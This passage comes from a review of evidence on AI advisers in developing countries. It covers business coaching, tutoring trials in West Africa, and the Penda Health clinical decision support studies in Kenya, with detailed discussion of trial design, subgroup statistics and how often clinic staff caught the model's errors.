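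Some newer advisers are designed to do more of that work. MAIA's *AI business coaching* describes Klinger's service, which has reached more than 13,600 entrepreneurs, mainly in Latin America. It keeps a profile of each business, proposes one step a week and asks within 24 hours how it went. Klinger's *Part 2* (2025) describes the weekly step as the practice that the system predicts will help that business most. In Kenya, Educate!, which runs business bootcamps for young people, began building an AI coach in 2025 after finding that many new owners lacked a clear idea of whether their businesses were profitable.

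If the system gives a single recommendation, the owner doesn't have to choose from a list, but the system must choose correctly for the business based only on messages. A wrong choice could do more harm than a wrong item in a list of five, because the owner sees no alternative. The evidence so far doesn't show whether a single recommendation is better than a list. In an evaluation with 102 Colombian coffee farmers, 55% reported directly carrying out changes that MAIA had recommended, but there was no comparison group, so the evaluation doesn't show what effect the service had.

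The adviser in the trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and a current one could probably do better. Before recommending a discount, it could ask for the purchase price, calculate how many more sales the owner would need to make up for the lower price, and suggest a two-day test. This would help an owner who has never done the calculation, but only if she knows what she pays for her stock.

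Training could also help owners judge advice. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a planned trial of a short online course that introduces generative AI alongside business practices such as marketing and inventory management. In Tanzania, researchers working with IPA, an organisation that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, are testing voice-based training and a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners.

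The closest trial to the Kenyan one is under way in Kampala. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes giving 166 owners an adviser designed to help them understand their customers and increase demand, while another 166 go without. The researchers will measure business practices, sales and profits in several survey rounds, and the study runs until the end of 2027. It has about half as many owners as the Kenyan trial, so it may not be able to show whether the advice hurts weaker businesses again.

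## When weaker users lose and when they gain

In studies of office and call-centre work, AI has mostly helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. In classrooms in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, weaker students probably gained too, but less than stronger students did. A clear loss among weaker users, like that of the Kenyan business owners, is much rarer.

### Office and customer-service work

The belief that AI helps weaker workers most comes from studies of older models. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main ones. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations, and people who started out worse gained more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their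 company introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced barely improved.

One likely reason is that the assistant's suggestions contain some of what good agents already know. An experienced agent would have written much the same reply anyway, so she gains little from the suggestion.

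A later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a similar pattern, but also that the best agents did worse with AI help. *Generative AI in Action* describes an assistant that diagnosed each customer's problem and drafted a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with low earlier ratings improved most. Those in the top fifth got worse ratings because of the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents handled several chats at once, and using the assistant kept them away from each chat for longer. Across all agents, service became faster and better rated, but the share of customers who came back didn't clearly change. The evidence that weaker agents improved is therefore stronger for speed and ratings than for solving the customer's problem.

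The evidence on software developers is mixed. According to Cruces and colleagues, three field experiments with 4,867 developers found larger gains among the less experienced, while an analysis of data on more than 160,000 developers found gains mainly among the experienced.

Companies also choose whom they hire, so even the weakest agent in these studies had passed some screening. To compare people with very different schooling, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant read a fictional email from a boss, studied several sources of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

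Without the assistant, participants who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less education. The assistant raised scores by 0.834 in the more educated group and by 1.242 in the less educated group, which reduced the gap to about 0.14 (0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242).

This was also a business problem, yet here AI narrowed the gap. The Argentine participants, however, had every fact they needed in front of them and could give them all to the assistant. The researchers graded the written reply, and nobody had to carry out the plan. A Kenyan shopkeeper has to know which facts to mention, and she earns nothing from a well-written plan until it brings in customers.

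### Tutoring in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana

Tutoring resembles business advice in that the student has to use it after the chat ends. Three randomized trials in West Africa tested what students could do on their own afterwards. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) studied maths lessons in Sierra Leone. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) is a World Bank evaluation of an after-school English programme in Nigeria. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) evaluated Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, in Ghana.

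| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning feature | Microsoft Copilot, based on GPT-4 | Rori |
| Use | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks | Two 30-minute sessions a week, February to August 2023 |
| What chance assigned | 48 classrooms | 1,328 students | 11 schools |
| Students in the main analysis | 1,423 | 654 | 477 |
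| Average effect (standard deviations) | 0.26 | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English | 0.36 |
| Extra effect per standard deviation of earlier score | 0.195 | 0.151 | No estimate |

In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Gemini's messages were mostly guiding questions, and only about 2% gave direct solutions. The average gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, although the interval for the gain ran from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

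Students who started with better maths scores gained more. The estimated effect was 0.25 standard deviations on the maths test for a student with an average starting score, 0.45 for one who started a standard deviation higher, and 0.06 for one who started a standard deviation lower. A straight line through these estimates implies a loss for students who started more than about 1.3 standard deviations below average, but few students started that low, and the true relationship may not be a straight line. Grade 7 students did slightly worse with Gemini (by 0.08), while grade 8 students gained about 0.35. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so the small loss is weak evidence of harm. *Teaching with Gemini* suggests that poor reading is one barrier for students who start behind, but the effect did not clearly vary with students' reading scores.

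In Nigeria, pairs of students shared a computer while teachers gave them a starting prompt and kept them on task. The estimated effect was 0.46 standard deviations for a student who had scored one standard deviation above average in an earlier exam, and 0.16 for a student who had scored one standard deviation below. Students from better-off homes also gained more. De Simone and colleagues mention that for many poorer students this was among their first experiences with a computer. Differences in attendance explain little of the gap by earlier score. For each additional standard deviation of earlier score, students attended about a third of a day more and the estimated effect rose by 0.151. Each day of attendance added about 0.03 standard deviations, so the extra attendance accounts for only about 0.01 of that rise.

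The Nigerian figures have a larger problem, because 36% of the students who won a place and 50% of those who missed out did not take the final test. De Simone and colleagues calculated that, allowing for these missing students, the overall effect would be between 0.26 and 0.33, which is reassuring. But leaving out one large school cuts the effect to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in a World Bank review also titled *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reran the code and reproduced every table and figure, which rules out calculation errors but doesn't solve the problem of the missing students.

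In Ghana, students with Rori improved by 5.1 questions out of 35, compared with 2.1 for other students. Henkel and colleagues analysed the 477 students as if each had been randomly assigned separately, although whole schools were randomly assigned. Students in one school share teachers, so their results tend to be correlated. For a later Rori pilot, AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024) uses an estimate that 9% of the variation in maths scores is between groups of students. If the same were true of progress in these 11 schools, with about 43 students each, the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large (the square root of 1 + 42 × 0.09). The confidence interval for the extra gain of 3 questions would then run from about 0 to 6.

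Rori's effect on weaker students is also hard to judge from this trial. The 160 students who missed the final test had lower starting scores than those who took it. Some students started with full marks, so their scores couldn't rise, which would make Rori look better for weak students than for strong ones even if it helped both equally.

Only the Sierra Leonean trial kept lesson time the same in both groups. The Nigerian students got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and the Ghanaian students practised maths during study time. Some of their gains may come from the extra practice rather than the model.

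### Comparing the tasks

The table compares these studies and the Kenyan business trial on three features of the task.

| Task | Can the user use the answer as given? | Must the user choose among suggestions? | Does a teacher or supervisor stand between model and user? | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service at Alibaba | Often | A little | No | Weaker agents |
| Business email in Argentina | Mostly | A little | No | Less educated people |
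| Maths in Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes | Stronger students |
| English in Nigeria | No | No | Yes | Stronger students |
| Maths in Ghana | No | No | Partly: teachers helped with technical problems | Unknown |
| Kenyan businesses | No | Yes | No | Stronger owners, while weaker ones lost |

The five known results are all consistent with the idea that the effect on weaker users depends on whether they can use the answer as given. A finished reply can make up for skill the user lacks, but a maths explanation or a business suggestion still needs work, and people who are already good at the subject can do more with it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reaches the related conclusion from earlier experiments that gains were most consistent on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous tasks depended more on the user's skill and strategy with AI.

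Having to choose among suggestions may explain why weaker Kenyan owners lost money instead of just gaining less. But the Kenyan trial is the only case in the table where users had to choose from a list, so anything else unusual about that trial could also explain the losses.

A teacher may protect weaker students by setting the task and stopping them from copying answers. *Ambitious AI in Education Can Beat $11 Per Child Phone Tutoring* (Vota, 2026) describes a Turkish trial in which about 1,000 students practised maths with GPT-4. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but on an exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed this harm, so a tool's design can provide some of the same protection as a teacher.

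The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* reports a larger loss from a Chinese study of students who took up AI on their own, whose monthly exam results fell by 1.4 standard deviations after five months. The study was observational, so something else, such as a parent leaving to work elsewhere, could have both led students to use AI and lowered their marks.

Supervision was much closer in a British trial with 165 students than in the African classrooms. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors checked every message before the student saw it. They approved 76.4% of the messages with tiny edits or none, and students did at least as well as those taught by human tutors alone. Most services in low-resource settings couldn't pay for that much checking.

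The explanation is tentative, partly because it was formed after the results were known. With six tasks and three features, many other explanations would fit equally well. One is that the workplace studies measured what people did with AI's help, while the tutoring trials measured what they could do without it. Cruces and colleagues measured both. When participants answered further questions without the assistant, those with less education who had used it earlier kept a gain of only 0.171 standard deviations, down from 1.242 with it.

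Older learning software is a partial counterexample. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that software with pre-written exercises especially helped lower-performing students when schools used it alongside normal teaching. Those students also had to learn from the material, so that requirement doesn't always favour stronger users. The software matched exercises to each student's needs, whereas teachers in Sierra Leone prepared lessons for the whole class that may have been too hard for students who were behind.

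"Weaker" users may know less about the subject or be less skilled at using a language model. In an experiment on self-study of a technical subject, Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that skill at getting, filtering and checking a language model's answers predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or even lost. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made results less unequal. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found a link between knowledge and skill, since students with more prior knowledge were also more likely to question the AI actively and critically. That study could not assign students' habits at random, so teaching those habits to other students might help less than these results suggest.

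Better models should give answers that users can use as given on more tasks, which would probably help weaker users most. But students still have to do the learning themselves. Google's own researchers expect that better accuracy, explanation or personalization won't automatically produce strong gains for students who start behind, and that such gains will require changes to teaching and classroom activities.

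### Why a gap is harder to detect than an average

More trials would help, but only large ones can say much about who gains. Suppose a trial has N users and assigns half of them to the advice system. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, which for simplicity is the same in every group. The average effect is the difference between the means of two groups of N/2 users. The variance of each mean is σ² ÷ (N/2), so

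variance of the average effect = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N,

and its standard error is 2σ/√N.

Now split the users into a weaker and a stronger half. Each half has N/2 users, of whom N/4 have the advice system and N/4 don't. The effect within one half therefore has a variance of 4σ²/N + 4σ²/N = 8σ²/N. The gap is the difference between two such effects, and because they come from different people, their variances add:

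variance of the gap = 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N.

The standard error of the gap between the halves is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. The Kenyan business trial came close to this ratio, with an interval 0.22 standard deviations wide for the average effect and 0.42 wide for the gap.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so halving one takes four times as many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. This gives the following sample sizes:

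| What the trial should detect | Users needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 784 |
| A gap of 0.2 between the halves | 3,136 |
| A gap of 0.1 between the halves | 12,544 |

A gap as large as the average effect takes four times the sample, and a gap half as large takes sixteen times.

Small trials also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 784 users, an estimated gap must reach 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is 0.1, any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true gap.

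Some researchers try to avoid the problem by testing the stronger and weaker halves of users separately. Suppose the effect is 0.30 in the stronger half and 0.15 in the weaker half, each with a standard error of 0.12. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that only stronger users benefit. The difference between the effects is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.17, which is compatible with no difference.

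Researchers can get more from the same sample by using each person's exact starting score instead of splitting people into halves. If starting scores follow a bell curve, a split at the median loses about a third of the information. In Nigeria, the standard error for the change in effect per standard deviation of earlier score was 0.072, only slightly larger than the 0.068 for the average effect.

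The Sierra Leone trial assigned Gemini to whole classrooms. Some unusually good classrooms may have received it by chance, which makes the average effect harder to estimate. But strong and weak students sat in the same classrooms, so much of that luck cancels out when researchers compare them. The standard error was 0.115 for the average effect but only 0.060 for the change in that effect per standard deviation of starting score. The evidence that stronger students gained more is therefore firmer than the evidence on the size of the average gain.

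That advantage disappears when the comparison is between schools. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned trial of Rori with 8,100 students in 45 Ghanaian schools. The researchers expect implementation to work better in some types of school than in others. If there are three types, each will have about 15 schools, and adding students to those schools would improve the comparison only slightly.

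### Testing many subgroups

A trial usually records gender, age, schooling, income and more, and each offers another comparison. At the 5% threshold, a comparison with no true difference behind it still has a 5% chance of producing one. With k independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 23% for five comparisons, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. *Teaching with Gemini* reports how the effect varied with five student characteristics: maths, reading, gender, age and grade. The p-value for starting maths was 0.002, which becomes 0.01 and is still significant. De Simone and colleagues report three such comparisons in their Nigerian study. Their p-value for earlier exam scores was about 0.04, which becomes about 0.11 and is no longer significant.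 The Nigerian result is better read as support for the one from Sierra Leone than as strong evidence by itself.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real differences harder to detect. With ten comparisons, a trial needs about 70% more users to keep the same chance of detecting any given difference.

The gender gap in the Nigerian trial shows how a subgroup result can mislead. Girls gained about 0.38 standard deviations, while boys gained nothing. But De Simone and colleagues warn that a girls-only school, which had done worse than the others before the programme, seems to have influenced the result. In Sierra Leone, the difference between girls and boys was small and could easily be due to chance.

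Researchers can limit false findings by publicly registering their subgroups before they see the results. The registration should state how they will divide people, because moving the dividing line gives them more chances of a false finding. Cruces and colleagues, for example, registered their definition of low education in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever definition produced the largest gap. Registration also lets readers see what a study left out. The Sierra Leonean plan included separate effects for five areas of maths, but the researchers dropped these, explaining in the published report that the test had too few questions on each.

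Even with a registered split, the Kampala trial may be too small to reliably detect a gap the size of the Kenyan one, which was 0.27 standard deviations. If it is as precise per owner as the Kenyan trial, it will have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.42 standard deviations. It would be more useful for several trials of similar advisers to register the same split and later combine their results than for each to choose its own.

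## Whether clinic staff catch wrong advice: the Kenyan studies

The Kenyan business owners had nobody to check the model's advice, but in a clinic a trained health worker reads the advice first and can reject it before it affects a patient. Three studies at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, looked at what staff did with advice from AI Consult. AI Consult is clinical decision support, meaning software that comments on a health worker's diagnosis or treatment plan.

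Clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor, see most of Penda's patients. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri describes a team that may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### How AI Consult reads a note

Penda introduced the first version of the tool in February 2024. An officer pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback, and received comments from GPT-4o on the record so far. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Staff tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, so an officer who was confident but wrong had little reason to use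 it.

The second version, from January 2025, has no button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The officer finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on.
2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of relevant guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of minor and serious problems.
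3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her plan unchanged.

Njeri once saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and thought he had a cold. She got a yellow message to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

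The model could help only because the heart rate was in the record. Penda therefore made missing vital signs a reason for a red warning. It was more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because early versions gave so many red warnings about those gaps that staff might have begun to ignore all red warnings. Penda also considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

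### An audit of 1,469 visits

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 30 Kenyan doctors reviewed visits from July to September 2024, when staff still used the button. The doctors compared the original note, the model's answer and the final note.

The audit's sample covered only the most detailed of the four types of feedback, which ran to several paragraphs. According to Obong'o and colleagues' figures, staff chose that type on its own in about 11% of uses in those months and mostly preferred a short summary. The audit's percentages may therefore not hold for typical use.

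| Finding | Visits | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Original note raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
| Model's answer contained invented or inaccurate content | 50 | 3.4% |
| Model's answer contained a harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation reached the final record, fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |
| Existing risk fully removed with the model's help | 67 | 4.6% |
| Existing risk partly removed with the model's help | 51 | 3.5% |
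| Staff kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 | 25% |

The abstract says that the tool helped to fully remove a risk in 118 visits. According to the full results, the risk was fully removed in 67 of those visits and partly removed in the other 51. The abstract's figure of 12.1% is 67 out of the 552 visits in which staff changed the record in response to the model.

Some of the invented content came from misread abbreviations. The model read "FGC", which meant fair general condition, as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The doctors rated 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was recommending an unsuitable medicine.

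By these figures, staff were poor at separating harmful advice from helpful advice. They let 58% of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115) into the record but acted on helpful advice about a risky note only about 25% of the time (118 of 480). If they had followed all the advice, and the helpful advice had worked, visits with a reduced risk would have outnumbered visits with harmful advice in the record by about four to one. The actual ratio was less than two to one. These counts don't reflect how serious each risk was.

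Inertia may explain much of this, since staff changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major cases and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's note. If the officer then left the note unchanged, that could count as following harmful advice, whereas leaving a note unchanged after a good suggestion counted as ignoring it. The audit therefore doesn't show that staff found bad advice more convincing than good advice.

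The results also depend on who judged the answers. One doctor contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. In an earlier review of 100 visits, Penda's own quality team found no unsafe answers among the 99 it scored. If 7.8% of answers had been harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. If the team counted only major problems, which the later audit found in 2.5% of answers, the chance would have been about 8%. The team and the later auditors probably applied different standards.

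Staff ratings were even more favourable, with a thumbs up for 99.5% of the answers that staff rated in 2024. A service that relied on these ratings would have seen almost no sign of the harmful advice. Penda followed up the harmful recommendations and found no patient harmed by them, but it relied on the clinics' own records and incident reports.

### Fewer errors, with coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in their abstract, although the two groups add up to 39,579. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and logged the signals they would have seen.

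OpenAI selected 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. They rated history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From 1 March, after a month of getting used to the tool, officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

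The published figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that the unusually high error rates without the tool and a non-standard measure of error may have inflated the reductions. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

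As with the Kenyan vignettes, raters' preference for fuller text could explain part of the difference. The physicians saw only the written record, and the tool prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. An officer who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look careless to the physicians. Errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%, a pattern that better note-writing alone might produce.

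The colours gave some warning of errors, at least for diagnosis and treatment. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in each category, grouped by the last signal given there.

| Last signal | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

When the tool showed a green tick, the physicians still found a treatment error about a third of the time. Staff can't catch a mistaken tick by reading carefully, because no text comes with it.

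In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. Officers with the tool initially left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as officers who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then sped up the software and had experienced colleagues coach the others. It also told each officer how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. The rate among officers with the tool fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group.

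The study therefore measured the tool and the coaching together. Officers also seem to have learned from the warnings, because the share of visits in which their first attempt triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it.

About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading sign of how good their care was, because those who the physicians judged had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of the others).

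Staff can also miss a warning because it doesn't reach them. In the first month, the tool generated several red warnings about an infant with low blood oxygen, who died. It isn't clear whether the officer saw them, because red warnings didn't display reliably then. Penda's review of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Of the 18 authors, 10 worked for Penda and 7 for OpenAI. These ties made a more independent trial valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

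### The randomized trial

The Gates Foundation funded the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which began four days after the earlier study ended. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help for the tool but had no role in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to work with the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failure. Treatment failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

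Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Both can be correct because the proportion of patients who saw an officer with the tool differed between clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 saw one with it. The table combines these patient numbers with invented failure rates, chosen so that the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic.

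| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, patients | 585 | 90 |
| Pipeline, failure rate | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Zimmerman, patients | 401 | 1,088 |
| Zimmerman, failure rate | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Both clinics, failure rate | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most of the tool's patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic. It also accounts for the fact that some officers may see sicker patients or have worse results than others. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, though it depends on how well the statistical model describes these differences between clinics and officers.

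Coverage of the trial can give opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the raw rates. Michigan Public reports the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model used for these estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, so this count is weaker evidence of a consistent benefit than it seems.

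### Better notes, similar treatment

The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes from visits with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Some of this improvement may come from the model's own writing, because officers could copy its suggestions into the notes.

There was less evidence that the tool changed what patients received. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the tool group and 79% in the other group. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Wrong malaria prescriptions and malnutrition diagnoses also did not differ clearly between the groups. Some of these comparisons involved very few patients, so they could have missed real differences.

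Spending on antibiotics averaged $0.15 less per patient with the tool (interval $0.04 to $0.25). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The saving was larger than the cost of running the model, which was about $0.04 per patient. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the $0.04 leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

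### What staff did with red warnings

The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Staff followed 195 of the warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all.

The physicians judged the staff's choice justified in only 284 cases. Even if the other 716 include every outright rejection, at least 484 came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. Since most of the advice was sound, the most likely explanation is that the physicians thought these officers should have followed more of it.

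The main failure here was that staff did not use good advice. The sample contained only 42 unsafe warnings, too few to show much about how well staff catch bad ones, so the earlier audit remains the better evidence on that. In the study of Nigerian clinics by Abaluck and colleagues, results also depended on staff choices, because health workers decided whether to revise their plans after reading the model's feedback.

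Advice can be appropriate without being useful to the person reading it. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. An officer with a full waiting room may start to skim the messages if half of them don't help. Staff who used the first version also said they lost confidence when an answer didn't fit their clinic, such as one suggesting a medicine they couldn't get.

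### Why patients didn't clearly benefit

The tool may have had no effect on recovery. Many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up without treatment, so a better diagnosis may not change how they feel two weeks later. Prescribing did not clearly change, which fits this explanation.

A real benefit could also have been too small for the trial to detect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio were 0.77, a trial this precise would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in three. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

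Penda's care may also have been too good already for the tool to improve the 14-day result much. Treatment failed for only 2% of patients. Penda regularly audits its officers' work, and an earlier system of fixed rules had helped to raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Some benefits, such as better control of blood pressure, would also take longer than 14 days to appear. The notes had much more room for improvement. The audit found safety concerns in 37% of them, and the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool.

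The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. All 16 clinics had access to the first version in 2024, and about half of the officers in the early 2025 study had used the second. Any of them in the trial's comparison group may have kept the habits they had learned. Officers in the same clinic could also learn from each other. The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, so the tool's effect may have been closer to its effect in the first month of the 2025 study than to its effect after coaching.

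A small benefit seems more likely than none, but the evidence for it is weak. The adjusted results correspond to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. At $0.04 per patient in model fees, each failure avoided would cost about $8. A clinic network could reasonably keep such a cheap tool while the benefit remains uncertain, provided it continues to look for harm. Across the trial's two groups, 31 patients died or went to hospital, too few to rule out a rare but serious risk.

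### Rural and public clinics

Agweyu and colleagues warn that results from one private, urban network may not apply to rural or public clinics, which have different patients, staffing and equipment. They suggest the tool could help more where the standard of care is lower. A rural nurse may well make more mistakes that a model could catch.

But she may also be less able to act on a warning. Penda's officers had laboratories, scans, a fairly full stock of medicines and a reliable electronic record. Penda also had staff who could review more than 8,000 model responses a day and coach officers who ignored them. A public clinic that installed the same software without this support might get results like those of the first month, when officers with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as officers who couldn't see them.

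All three studies used GPT-4o. A newer model would probably misread fewer abbreviations, give less harmful advice and show fewer green ticks on plans with errors. But it wouldn't give a clinic a laboratory it lacks or make a busy officer read a warning. If wrong advice became rare, staff might also check the model's advice less carefully and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

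## How the choice of judge changes the result: the Nigerian clinic study

The physicians who rated Penda's clinic notes never met the patients. In the Nigerian city of Kano, Abaluck and colleagues had some care plans rated both by the doctors who treated the patients and by academic doctors who only read about them. They also asked the health workers who wrote the plans for their opinion, and compared the plans with laboratory results. Depending on which one of these assessments someone saw, they could conclude that a language model greatly improved care or that it made almost no difference.

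### Two plans for every patient

The study ran from 30 January to 26 May 2025 at two private clinics. Its 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who train for three years in outreach and basic care. In understaffed public clinics, such workers often treat patients without a doctor. Each visit had six steps:

1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan covering the diagnosis, tests, medicines and advice. The plan could make a medicine conditional on a positive test.
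2. The record system sent the health worker's notes and plan to a language model, which returned comments.
3. The health worker revised the plan or left it unchanged, and the researchers kept both versions.
4. A doctor at the clinic examined the patient separately, wrote another plan and treated the patient.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the doctor had already ordered them.
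6. Usually that evening or the next day, the doctor read any new test results and rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without being told which was the revised one.

For ethical reasons, the health workers told patients nothing about their diagnosis, and neither of their plans affected treatment.

Comparing two plans for the same patient removes the differences between patients, which makes the estimates much more precise. With 450 patients, the standard error for the share of plans with an error was 1.6 percentage points. A trial that gave health workers the model for only half of the patients would have needed about 3,600 patients for the same precision.

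However, no health worker took a second look at a plan without the model's comments, so some of the improvement in revised plans could come from simply looking again. On the other hand, the study could understate the model's benefit if health workers remembered comments from earlier visits, because their first plans would then improve, leaving the model less to correct.

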